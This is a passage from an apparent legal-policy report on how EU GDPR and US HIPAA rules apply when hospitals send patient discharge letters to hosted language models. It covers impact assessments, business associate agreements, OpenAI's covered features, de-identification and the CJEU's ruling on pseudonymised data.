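The GDPR prescribes no format for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and hospitals have used many. In April 2026 the EDPB published a draft standard form, open for comment until 9 June (A&O Shearman, *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, 2026). The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) presents the form as a way to make compliance easier and more uniform across Europe. The form itself, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026), has fields for processors, sub-processors and secondary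 uses of the data. To fill them in, the hospital would have to find out about companies such as Cloudflare, and about any use the host makes of prompts for its own purposes.

### A short assessment of the discharge letter

Barberá's report on language-model risks offers a method for the risk part of an impact assessment, which it supplements but does not replace. The EDPB published the report in April 2025 after a request from the Croatian regulator, according to the EDPB's page on it. Because it is an outside expert's work, it does not bind regulators. It describes the technology as of March 2025, so a hospital has to check current products itself.

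The method begins by identifying risks and estimating the probability and severity of each. The user then chooses measures to reduce them, evaluates the remaining risk, and keeps monitoring the system once it is in use. Barberá applies the method to three cases, the first a customer-service chatbot. The hospital can follow the same steps, but it should not reuse the chatbot's risk ratings. Unlike customers who choose to type in their questions, the heart-failure patient has no part in sending her letter, and a leak could harm her much more.

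Suppose the hospital has a business contract with a host, leaves the default settings in place and sends each letter whole. A simple scale is enough for a first assessment of the risk. Likelihood is high if the hospital should expect an event at least once a year, medium if it should expect one every few years, and low if the event would come as a surprise. Severity is high if the patient could lose her health, job or reputation, medium if she would mainly suffer distress, and low if she would suffer inconvenience. The risk is high if one rating is high and the other is high or medium. It is medium if both ratings are medium, or if one is high and the other is low. Otherwise it is low.

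| Threat | Before (likelihood, severity) | Measures | After (likelihood, severity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens letters with a stolen staff login | Medium, high: high risk | Login codes, access only for the treating team, alerts for unusual use | Low, high: medium risk |
| Someone reads or steals a letter from the host's logs | Medium, high: high risk | Exemption from storage and human review, name and birth date removed | Low, medium: low risk |
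| The host uses letters to improve its own products | Medium, medium: medium risk | Precise instructions, data sharing switched off, a check whenever terms change | Low, medium: low risk |
| Someone copies a letter from the host's working memory | Low, high: medium risk | Name and birth date removed | Low, medium: low risk |
| A wrong dose in a summary reaches the family doctor | High, high: high risk | The hospital doctor checks every summary | High, high: high risk |

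These ratings are judgements, and another hospital could reasonably choose different ones. Limiting access to the treating team greatly reduces the number of patients a stolen login exposes, but does little for those whose letters the intruder opens, so the severity stays high. Removing the name makes a letter copied from memory less harmful, but no harder to copy. It helps less in a small town where neighbours might recognise the patient from the details.

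The risk of a wrong dose belongs in the assessment, even though it has nothing to do with secrecy, because Article 35 covers all risks to people's rights and freedoms. It is also the hardest risk to reduce. Suppose the hospital sends 20,000 letters a year and the model gets the dose wrong in one summary out of 200, which makes 100 wrong summaries. If doctors catch nine in ten, which may be optimistic at the end of a long shift, ten still reach a family doctor every year. The risk rating therefore stays high, and the hospital would have to consult the regulator before starting.

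Changing the design works better than adding more checks. Ordinary software can copy the drugs and doses from the record into the summary, leaving the model to write only the sentences around them. Wrong doses should then be rare, and the risk falls to medium. Article 25 calls for this kind of decision, which is much cheaper to make before the hospital buys the system. The hospital should still count errors once the tool is in use, because the assumed rate of one in 200 may be wrong.

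A controller can be fined even if it rates its own risks as low. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in an impact assessment and still received a fine under Article 35. The reasons behind each rating therefore matter more than the rating itself, and a regulator is likely to be most suspicious of an assessment that rates nearly every risk as low.

### What the Irish regulator found in AI products

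Ireland's Data Protection Commission has probably examined more AI products than any other European regulator, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. It supervised work on AI at Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. According to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), it did most of this through a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it comments on products before launch.

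Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services. AI now accounts for a quarter of its contacts with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of those AI contacts (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). In 2021, AI accounted for one in 35 (Gazette.ie, *GDPR remains 'fundamental' to AI regulation*, 2026). Most contacts about AI ended in recommendations, though the DPC (2026) stresses that it is ready to intervene urgently where companies do not deal with risks satisfactorily.

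The most prominent problem was transparency, meaning what companies tell people about the use of their data. It came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Since most of these outcomes were recommendations, the figure does not show how often companies broke the law. Some companies withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as keeping fraudsters from learning how a detection system works. The regulator also focused on companies that use legitimate interests as the legal basis for training AI, and it reports improvements in data minimisation and the protection of children.

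The regulator found faults in privacy notices that a hospital could easily repeat. Some notices were hard to find, and others did not address the people whose data the company used or appeared only in features those people never opened. The regulator insists that companies inform people before processing starts, and that explaining later does not make up for failing to do so. Arthur Cox reports that after the regulator raised concerns about a chatbot run by the online marketplace Etsy, the company added a link to its help centre and a statement of how long it keeps the data.

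A line about "AI tools" deep in the hospital's website would fail the heart-failure patient in much the same way, since she has no reason to look for it. Her admission papers are a better place to tell her that an outside company's model may summarise her letter and how long that company keeps it.

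## What US health-privacy law requires of a model host

If the hospital that treated the heart-failure patient were in Ohio, HIPAA would govern her discharge letter. Like the GDPR, HIPAA keeps the hospital responsible for the letter, requires a contract between the hospital and the host, and requires both to protect the data in proportion to the risk. But it restricts sharing records for care less than the GDPR does, and it gives a hospital fewer rights against its host. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and state attorneys general enforce it.

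### Who counts as a business associate

HIPAA calls the insurers, clearinghouses and healthcare providers it covers "covered entities". According to the *Definitions* page of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a provider is covered only if it sends health information electronically in connection with standard transactions such as insurance claims. Nearly every American hospital bills insurers this way, but a therapist who takes only cash and never files a claim may fall outside the law.

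A business associate is a person or company, outside the covered entity's own workforce, that creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on the covered entity's behalf. The definition includes data analysis and processing, so it covers a host that receives a discharge letter and returns a summary. It also covers subcontractors, so if a hospital buys its summarising tool from a software company that forwards the letters to a model developer, both companies are business associates, and the software company needs its own BAA with the developer.

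Companies that merely carry data, such as the postal service or an internet provider, are exempt as "conduits". HHS's cloud computing guidance limits the exemption to services that only transmit data, with whatever brief storage that takes. A model host also processes the data, so it does not qualify even if it stores nothing. Cloudflare, which decrypts requests on their way to OpenAI, is a closer case. The definition of a business associate includes transmission services that need routine access to PHI, and a company that decrypts every request probably has such access.

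A BAA must set out what the host may do with PHI. It must also commit the host to following the Security Rule, reporting incidents, binding its subcontractors, and returning or destroying the data when the contract ends, where feasible. Unlike Article 28 of the GDPR, HIPAA gives the hospital no right to audit the host or see its security documents, though HHS notes that customers can negotiate for both. HHS does not certify cloud products, so a host that advertises itself as "HIPAA-certified" can at best be relying on a private auditor.

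A hospital that lets a host handle PHI without a BAA breaks the law even if nothing leaks. Oregon Health & Science University settled with HHS in 2016 after storing data on more than 3,000 people with a cloud company that had not signed one. The host must also comply with the law, whether or not it has signed a BAA. A host that did not know it held PHI has a defence if it fixes the problem within 30 days of when it knew or should have known. That defence would matter to a chatbot company when a doctor pastes a letter containing PHI into a personal account, but it would not help the hospital.

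### A host that has no key

If the hospital encrypts its letters, keeps the key to itself, and pays a cloud company only to store the files, the company is still a business associate under HIPAA, even though it cannot read them. HHS decided this in 2016 guidance that is still on its website. Cloud companies and the healthcare organisations that HIPAA covers had previously debated whether the law applied to such a business, according to *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016), an account of the guidance by the law firm ZwillGen.

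Part of the reasoning is that the law counts a company that "maintains" PHI as a business associate, and a company can maintain a file it cannot open. HHS also notes that encryption protects only the confidentiality of the data, while the Security Rule covers integrity and availability as well. Malicious software can corrupt an encrypted medication list as easily as a readable one, and encryption does not ensure that a doctor can open the list when it is needed. The company could also lock the hospital out over a billing dispute, which HHS treats as an impermissible use of the data.

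HHS lets the parties agree that the hospital alone will handle user logins if only the hospital controls who can view the files, but the company must still guard the administrative tools that run its storage. If a thief copies the files without the key, it is not a reportable breach as long as the encryption meets HHS's standard.

If the rule depended on who held the key, a storage company without it would not be legally answerable to HHS for backups or protection against ransomware. One can still fairly object that the current rule puts paperwork on companies that pose little risk to privacy, and ZwillGen acknowledges that reasonable people may disagree.

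A model host usually has to hold the letter in readable form while the model works on it. Confidential computing comes closest to an exception, because it is meant to keep the machine's operator from reading the memory. HHS's reasoning does not depend on whether the operator can read the data, so a host using this technology would almost certainly still need a BAA.

### What the host may do with the letter

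The Privacy Rule lets a hospital use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Summarising the letter for the family doctor is treatment, preparing the bill is payment, and checking the quality of last month's letters falls under operations. The hospital therefore does not need the separate exception for health data that a European hospital needs under Article 9 of the GDPR.

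The host may do only what the BAA allows. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of official answers, adds that a BAA may not authorise uses that would break the Privacy Rule if the hospital carried them out itself. Training a general commercial model on identifiable letters would normally fail that test without the patients' authorisation. A hospital should still check whether the BAA lets the host de-identify the letters, because HIPAA does not restrict data that meets its de-identification standard.

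HIPAA has an exception for the host's own "proper management and administration". An older version of OpenAI's BAA, apparently from November 2024, includes it. The exception probably gives American hosts stronger legal grounds for checking prompts for abuse than they have in Europe, where a host that does so for its own purposes may become a controller and lack an Article 9 exception.

The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* explains that these rules are mostly the same for all PHI, with psychotherapy notes as the main exception. HIPAA therefore protects a letter written after an overdose in much the same way as one about heart failure, although a separate federal regulation restricts records from many addiction treatment programmes.

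### Minimum necessary

The minimum-necessary principle requires only reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what the purpose needs. It does not apply to "disclosures to or requests by a health care provider for treatment", according to the regulation as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*. The hospital can therefore send the family doctor the whole letter, or the whole chart, for treatment.

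The wording of the treatment exception to HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule suggests that it does not let a hospital send a whole chart to a hosted model, even if the resulting summary serves treatment. The exception depends on who receives or requests the data, and a host that runs a model does not furnish health care. A provider who receives PHI to treat a patient does not need a business associate agreement (BAA), so a host that signs one has a weak claim to the exception.

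A hospital could reply that its own doctor, a provider, requests the record through the tool, and that the host only helps. This argument is reasonable when a doctor asks for a summary of the patient in front of her, but weaker when software summarises every letter overnight.

HHS lets an organisation use an entire medical record without justifying each case if its written policies identify the whole record as the amount reasonably necessary for a given purpose. A hospital could adopt such a policy for chart summaries, where an old note about a drug allergy may matter. But it would struggle to justify sending the patient's name, which the model doesn't need.

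Hosts have little reason to help customers judge how much health information they need to send. In OpenAI's older business associate agreement, the parties agree that all the protected health information the customer sends is the minimum OpenAI requires, so the customer is responsible for any excess.

HHS's *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2021) included a further exception for coordinating an individual patient's care. It covered disclosures to health plans and providers, so it would not have applied to a model host either. The resulting revision takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals will need to check their minimum-necessary policies against the final text.

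### Risk analysis, and a stalled reform

The Security Rule requires the hospital and the host each to analyse and manage the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI. HHS expects the hospital to understand the service well enough to do its own analysis rather than simply adopt the host's, so the hospital needs to know about abuse logs, uploaded files and connected tools. A hospital that has already written an impact assessment under the GDPR would have most of the material for this analysis.

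The current rule leaves room for judgement. Encryption, for instance, is an "addressable" measure. An organisation that finds it unreasonable in its circumstances can document why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that is reasonable. In January 2025 HHS proposed removing most of this flexibility. The proposal would make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory, with few exceptions, and require business associates to confirm in writing every year that they had put the technical safeguards in place. This would help hospitals, which currently cannot insist on seeing a host's security documents unless their contract allows it.

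HHS had planned final action on the proposal for May 2026, but the government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Such dates are nonbinding planning estimates, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), and the existing rule still applies.

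The EHR Association, which represents suppliers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The complaint is fair, although a rule that named a standard would become outdated.

### When something leaks

A host that discovers a breach of unsecured PHI, meaning PHI not encrypted to the required standard, must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell the patients. It must also tell HHS and, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the news media in that state.

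These periods are long compared with the GDPR's 72 hours for notifying the regulator. A BAA can shorten the host's deadline, and a hospital has good reason to ask for a fixed number of days. OpenAI's older agreement requires it only to report "promptly". The agreement also treats routine failed attacks, such as login attempts with a wrong password, as already reported, which is sensible because a large host sees them constantly.

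### What OpenAI's agreement covers

A signed BAA covers specific products and specific features within them. The newest version of OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, from November 2026, lists four forms of ChatGPT: ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians, ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace", and a version with the US government's FedRAMP security authorisation. It also lists ordinary and FedRAMP versions of the API, which lets a hospital's own software use the model. Both API versions require "modified retention", a setting that keeps prompts out of the logs used for abuse review.

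OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), published in March, rules out the Free, Plus, Pro and Business versions of ChatGPT. It allows ordinary Enterprise and Edu workspaces if the BAA names them, but the newer list omits them. A hospital with such a workspace should ask OpenAI whether PHI is still allowed there.

Inside an eligible ChatGPT workspace, the boundary runs between features that look much alike to a user.

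| Part of ChatGPT | Inside the BAA | Outside the BAA |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Search and research using OpenAI's own index of the web | Internet access for code that runs in a chat; browsing by the cloud version of the Work agent |
| Memory | Shared memory | "Improved memory", which draws on a member's past chats |
| Automation | Agents and team tasks within the workspace | Scheduled tasks that start when something happens in a connected app |
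| Codex, the coding agent | PHI that OpenAI processes | The program running on the hospital's own computers; outside services it contacts |

The exclusion of event-triggered tasks matters most for the discharge letter. The BAA does not cover PHI when ChatGPT summarises each letter as it arrives in a shared mailbox, which is the obvious way to automate the work. OpenAI switches the feature off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, but an administrator can switch it on for other work, and a ward may then start using it for letters. The hospital could get the same result under the BAA by having its own software send each letter through the API.

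OpenAI's coverage of a feature can change quickly, as it did with web search. In the March guide, OpenAI warned Enterprise customers that searches could pass information to outside search companies and must not involve PHI. It now runs searches from eligible workspaces on its own index and covers them. Features missing from both of its current lists are not automatically covered, so a hospital should treat a new ChatGPT feature as excluded until OpenAI lists it as covered.

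A hospital can still break the law when it uses a covered feature. For example, one covered feature is a tool for publishing websites on the public internet. A hospital that used it to publish a patient's letter would violate the Privacy Rule, no matter how carefully OpenAI handled the data.

OpenAI lists the API endpoints (the addresses to which software sends each type of request) that are eligible for PHI. They include those for ordinary prompts, uploaded files, overnight batches, speech transcription and training a customised model. Since publishing the list in January, OpenAI (2026) has added two endpoints, for "decisions" and live sessions. The listed endpoints are eligible even where OpenAI keeps the data. The older BAA let customers send PHI only to endpoints that qualified for zero retention, so a hospital that assumes a BAA means immediate deletion is relying on outdated terms.

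### What the hospital has to set up

The March guide makes API customers responsible for much of the work. The hospital must activate modified retention for each organisation account and project and send PHI only through those. It must manage logins through a single sign-on system, encrypt staff devices if it needs the data on them encrypted, monitor its own users, and keep its own backups. Staff may not put PHI in a support request, which they could easily do by attaching a screenshot of a garbled summary.

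The hospital also may not use the service to maintain its official patient records. The finished summary therefore belongs in the hospital's record system, where the patient can ask to see it or have it corrected.

OpenAI still screens API prompts automatically under modified retention. It can indefinitely keep the results, such as the type of alert and a confidence score, but not the text. If the results indicate persistent or serious violations of its policies, OpenAI can suspend access and end the BAA, and the hospital must stop sending PHI. A ward that depends on the tool therefore needs another way to write its letters.

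OpenAI's BAA covers overnight batches and Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement does not, so a hospital that wants to process the day's letters in bulk has a reason to prefer OpenAI. Anthropic's automatic blocking of most ineligible requests, however, protects better against an engineer's mistake than OpenAI's contract, which makes the customer responsible for choosing the right project.

AWS keeps a list of eligible services, which includes Bedrock. This is simpler to check, but the list does not distinguish between Bedrock's models. Some models, such as Claude Fable 5, have special storage terms, so the hospital also has to check each model.

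### What a contract cannot prevent

A BAA makes it a breach of contract, and usually of federal law, for an employee of the host to read the letter improperly, and it settles who pays. It does not physically prevent the employee from reading it. Critics can reasonably call this weak protection, because the hospital learns of a violation only if the host notices and reports it.

The payment may also be small. OpenAI's older BAA caps the company's total liability at the greater of $1 million or three times the customer's annual payments. If a breach exposed the letters of 500,000 patients and the hospital paid OpenAI $100,000 a year, the cap would be $1 million, or $2 per patient, to cover notices, telephone lines and legal costs. The agreement also leaves the hospital to test the model's accuracy and disclaims responsibility for errors, so the hospital bears the cost of a wrong diuretic dose.

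A hospital's billing company, lawyers and accountants have to read patient records to do their jobs, so Congress and HHS designed HIPAA to allow such companies access to PHI and regulate what they do with it. The same approach applies to a host that holds encrypted PHI without the key, because the duties attach to handling the data, whether or not the host can see it.

This answer is convincing for a billing company but less so for a model host, because the host's computation needs the text and its staff generally don't. A hospital using a model host therefore has to rely more on its own risk analysis, which can lead it to insist on a technical limit. OpenAI already requires one for its API by making modified retention a condition of the BAA. With that setting on, there is no abuse log of the letters for human reviewers to open, though some features may still store the letters. A hospital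 that signs a BAA and accepts whatever logging comes with it has met a legal requirement but has reduced the exposure very little.

### Patients who use chatbots themselves

HIPAA does not cover a consumer chatbot when the heart-failure patient pastes her own letter into it, because the company acts for her and not for the hospital. If the hospital offers her a chatbot on its website to explain the letter, the host acts for the hospital and needs a BAA, even if the model and the letter are the same.

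More records are likely to leave HIPAA's protection soon. The Privacy Rule revision that takes effect in January 2027 shortens the deadline for giving patients their records to 15 days and requires hospitals to transfer them to personal health apps free of charge, according to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026). *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" the revision will improve data sharing and care coordination. Patients benefit from getting their records quickly, but HIPAA stops protecting the copy that reaches an app they choose.

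The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, covers some of what HIPAA does not. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. Its Health Breach Notification Rule also requires companies that keep personal health records but are not covered by HIPAA to notify users and the FTC of breaches. The FTC counts a disclosure that the user did not authorise as a breach, even if no hacker was involved. It first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

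Under the rule, a personal health record must be able to draw information from several sources and be managed mainly for the individual. A chatbot that imports hospital records and fitness tracker readings probably qualifies. A general chatbot into which someone has pasted one letter may not. If it does not, the FTC would have to show that the company had deceived its users or treated them unfairly.

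Some states go further. Under Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most businesses since March 2024, a company needs consent to collect or share health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a person asked for. It needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. People can demand that a company delete their data, and they can sue, which HIPAA does not allow. In this respect, a patient in Seattle has a stronger remedy against a chatbot company she chose than against the host her hospital uses. The patient in Ohio has no comparable state law to protect the letter she pastes in, so she depends mainly on the FTC and the company's privacy policy.

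## Whether removing names takes a prompt outside the law

A hospital can replace the patient's name with a code before a discharge letter leaves its network. This limits the harm if the letter leaks, and it may also change which laws apply. If the host cannot tell whom the letter concerns, the GDPR arguably does not apply to the host, and HIPAA stops restricting the letter once enough identifying information has been removed. Whether either is true of a particular letter depends on three terms that people often treat as synonyms.

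### Pseudonymised, anonymous and de-identified

Under the GDPR, an organisation pseudonymises personal data by processing them so that nobody can attribute them to a particular person without additional information. It must keep that information separately and protect it with technical and organisational measures. For the discharge letter, the additional information is the table that matches code 7719 to the patient's name. If the hospital sends the table with the letter, it has not pseudonymised the letter.

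The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which is data that does not relate to an identified or identifiable person. A person is identifiable if someone could identify her by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR does not list details that must be deleted to make data anonymous. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, identifying someone means distinguishing her from others so that it becomes possible to treat her differently, which can be done without her name. For example, on a street full of dog walkers and people in black suits, the only person in a suit with a dog is identifiable. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

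Under HIPAA, health information that passes one of two tests is "de-identified" and no longer PHI. It can still be personal data in Europe. The EDPB advises controllers not to call data "de-identified" if people can still be identified from it, so a European hospital shouldn't copy the term from an American supplier's brochure into its privacy notice.

### HIPAA's two tests

Under the Safe Harbor test, the hospital must remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members.

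| Group | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| Person and place | Names; places smaller than a state; full-face photographs and similar images; biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints |
| Time | Dates linked to the person, except the year, together with exact ages over 89 |
| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; web addresses; IP addresses |
| Numbers | Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
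| Everything else | Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code |

The first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the patient. If the letter describes her as the town's former mayor, deleting the name isn't enough. The same rules apply to free text and database fields, but letters are harder to clean because a date of birth may appear as "her 70th birthday last Tuesday" instead of in a known field.

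Expert Determination replaces the checklist with the judgement of someone with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge. The expert must determine that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a person is very small, whether from the data alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. This test can allow a hospital to keep details that Safe Harbor prohibits, such as admission dates, if the recipient has little to compare them with. HIPAA sets no number for "very small", so two competent experts could disagree about the same set of letters.

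A hospital may attach a code to de-identified data so that it can re-identify the patient later. It must not derive the code from information about the patient, so it can use a random number but not the patient's initials and year of birth. It also must not disclose how it matches codes to people.

### The discharge letter with a code in place of the name

If the hospital replaces only the name, the letter still contains the patient's date of birth, so it fails Safe Harbor and remains PHI. If the software also replaces her date of birth with her age, 67, and calendar dates with "day 1" and "day 4", the letter passes, provided no other identifier remains. The request to check her kidney function in two weeks can stay because it is not a date.

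| Version of the letter | HIPAA | GDPR, for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Name replaced by a random code, date of birth kept | PHI | Personal data |
| All 18 identifiers removed, random code kept | De-identified, if the hospital has no actual knowledge that the rest identifies her | Personal data, because the hospital can match the code |
| Average diuretic dose of 5,000 heart-failure patients | De-identified | Normally anonymous |

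An American hospital that sends the second version needs no business associate agreement for it. HIPAA would not stop the host from training a model on it, though the hospital may want a contract that does. In Europe the same letter remains personal data for the hospital as long as the hospital can match the code to the patient, so it keeps its duties. Whether the letter is also personal data for the host is disputed.

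### The argument for leaving the GDPR behind

The case for treating the coded letter as outside the GDPR once it reaches the host has three steps:

1. The host has no key and no other reasonable way to link the letter to a person.
2. Information that an organisation cannot link to a person is not personal data for that organisation.
3. The GDPR's rules on processors and on transfers to other countries apply only to personal data, so the host is not bound by them and the hospital need not apply them.

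The law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation* suggests that a recipient who cannot reasonably obtain the key to pseudonymised data may process that data outside the GDPR's rules on personal data. It adds that identifiability can change, so organisations have to review it periodically.

The conclusion would greatly benefit hospitals, because they could use a host without negotiating instructions, sub-processors or audits, and without asking which governments could demand the data. Each step therefore deserves separate scrutiny, starting with the legal step in the middle, on which the EU's highest court has now ruled.

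### What the Court of Justice decided

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, resolved the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It then asked the consultancy Deloitte to assess whether shareholders and creditors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. The SRB later invited them to comment, and 2,855 did. It passed 1,104 comments to Deloitte, each carrying a random 33-digit code that only the SRB could match to a name.

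Several people complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The EDPS found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform people about who would receive their data. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The EDPS appealed, arguing that pseudonymised data are always personal data because a key exists.

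In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (4 September 2025), the CJEU held that pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, prevent everyone except the controller from identifying a person. The data are then not personal for anyone but the controller. The case concerned Regulation 2018/1725, but the CJEU interprets that law and the GDPR in the same way.

The CJEU attached two conditions. Deloitte must not be able to undo the protective measures while it processes the comments under its own control. The measures must also in fact prevent Deloitte from attributing the comments to people by other means, such as cross-checking them with other information. A means of identification does not count if the risk of identification is insignificant, for instance because the law prohibits using that means or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

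If the recipient passes the comments to a third party that may be able to identify who wrote them, the data become personal again, both for that transfer and for what the third party does with them.

The SRB nevertheless lost on the issue that had started the case, its duty to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data. That duty is part of the controller's relationship with those people, and it applies when the controller collects the data. The CJEU therefore judged identifiability from the SRB's perspective, regardless of whether Deloitte could identify anyone. A hospital in the same position would have to tell patients that a host receives their letters, even if every letter were anonymous to the host.

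This part of the judgment weakens the claim that the processor and transfer rules no longer apply, because many of those rules bind the hospital as well as the host. Article 28, for example, obliges the controller to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and the data are personal from the hospital's position when it hands them over. The CJEU's reasoning about the duty to inform does not automatically extend to Article 28, but it shows that a sender can still have duties when the recipient cannot identify the people in the data. Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers* adds that pseudonymisation alone does not decide who is a controller and who is a processor.

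The CJEU sent the case back to the General Court, but both parties then withdrew it, according to Digital Watch's *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. The General Court therefore never applied the two conditions to Deloitte.

### Why a processor may be different

The judgment forced the EDPB to reconsider its position. Its January 2025 draft on pseudonymisation had treated pseudonymised data as always personal, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In December 2025 the EDPB held an event to hear from outside experts and organisations. The GDPR provisions that participants found difficult included Article 28 and the transfer rules in Chapter V (EDPB, 2026).

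Under the July 2026 draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But when a processor handles data on a controller's behalf, whether the data are personal is judged from the controller's position. This exception decides most hospital cases. The hospital can identify the patient, so the letter is also personal data for the host, even if nobody there could identify her.

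The EDPB gives three reasons. First, the concept of a processor exists to stop controllers from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing. Second, the GDPR reinforces that concept by placing some duties directly on processors. Third, the contract and those duties have to work together for the processor to handle the data properly. The EDPB's list of duties for such processors includes the contract rules, security and the main rules on transfers, so its draft rejects the conclusion of the three-step argument.

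In one of the draft's examples, an agency that analyses customer records for an online shop's purposes holds personal data because the shop can identify the customers. In another, a research institute receives coded patient records from a hospital. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients, because it chooses its own purposes and methods, takes no instructions, and will never return the data. A host that summarises a letter for a hospital is much closer to the agency, because it works on the hospital's instructions and sends the result straight back to the hospital, the only organisation that holds the key.

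The objection to this position comes from the SRB case, in which Deloitte looked much like a processor. The SRB commissioned the work, selected the comments, set the question and supplied the secure server. In its pleading, the EDPS (2025) called Deloitte the SRB's "contractual partner" and argued that Deloitte was not the controller and was bound to the SRB by contract. The CJEU still held that the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. If a contractor working for the SRB can fall outside the law, a host working for a hospital should be able to as well.

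But the CJEU did not rule that Deloitte was a processor. It described Deloitte as an "independent valuer" and referred to processing under Deloitte's own control, which is how one would describe a controller. A valuer has to form its own opinion, which customers don't expect a summarising service to do.

The CJEU argued that an organisation that cannot identify anyone cannot fulfil duties that require identification, such as informing the people concerned. That argument also fits a host badly, because most of a processor's duties do not require identification. A host can encrypt a letter, delete it on request and report a security breach without knowing which patient the letter concerns. The US health department reasoned similarly when it decided that a cloud company storing files it cannot read is still a business associate.

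The EDPB's position therefore seems stronger for hosted models, though a court could disagree. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Europrivacy, and the final version may differ. A hospital that relies on the opposite view risks its regulator following the regulators' joint guidance.

If a host tried to avoid the exception by acting independently, as the research institute does, the letter would still be personal data for the hospital. The hospital would therefore have to justify the disclosure, as it must when a host uses prompts for its own purposes.

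Hosts sometimes promise in their terms not to re-identify anyone. Such a promise can support technical measures but cannot replace them. The CJEU disregards means of identification that the law prohibits, but the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as a ban by law, since the parties can change or ignore the contract.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to settle the matter with its Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, which would have amended the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. They wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also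 objected to letting the Commission decide through implementing acts when pseudonymised data stop being personal.

The member states largely agreed with them. Their ambassadors settled the negotiating position of the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. However, Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, says the same text contains a relative definition.

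The new provision, Article 29a, makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile. According to a note by the Council of the EU, it moves parts of two GDPR recitals into the binding articles, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. It then requires the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation may effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying someone. The definition therefore stays the same, and a separate article addresses the question the CJEU raised. The June version of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) also had a paragraph on passing pseudonymised data to a third party that can identify people, the situation the CJEU had warned about.

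The proposed GDPR changes are not law. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position. In late October it had none, and more than 1,000 amendments had been submitted. On 17 November the German news site Netzpolitik.org still listed the changes as planned on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this package.

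Even if the Council's text passes unchanged, hospitals may gain little, because the body that would write the opinion judges processors from the controller's position in its draft guidelines. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recalls its earlier warning that, without institutional reform, the authorities would read new exemptions as narrowly as they had read the old law.

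### How many names the software misses

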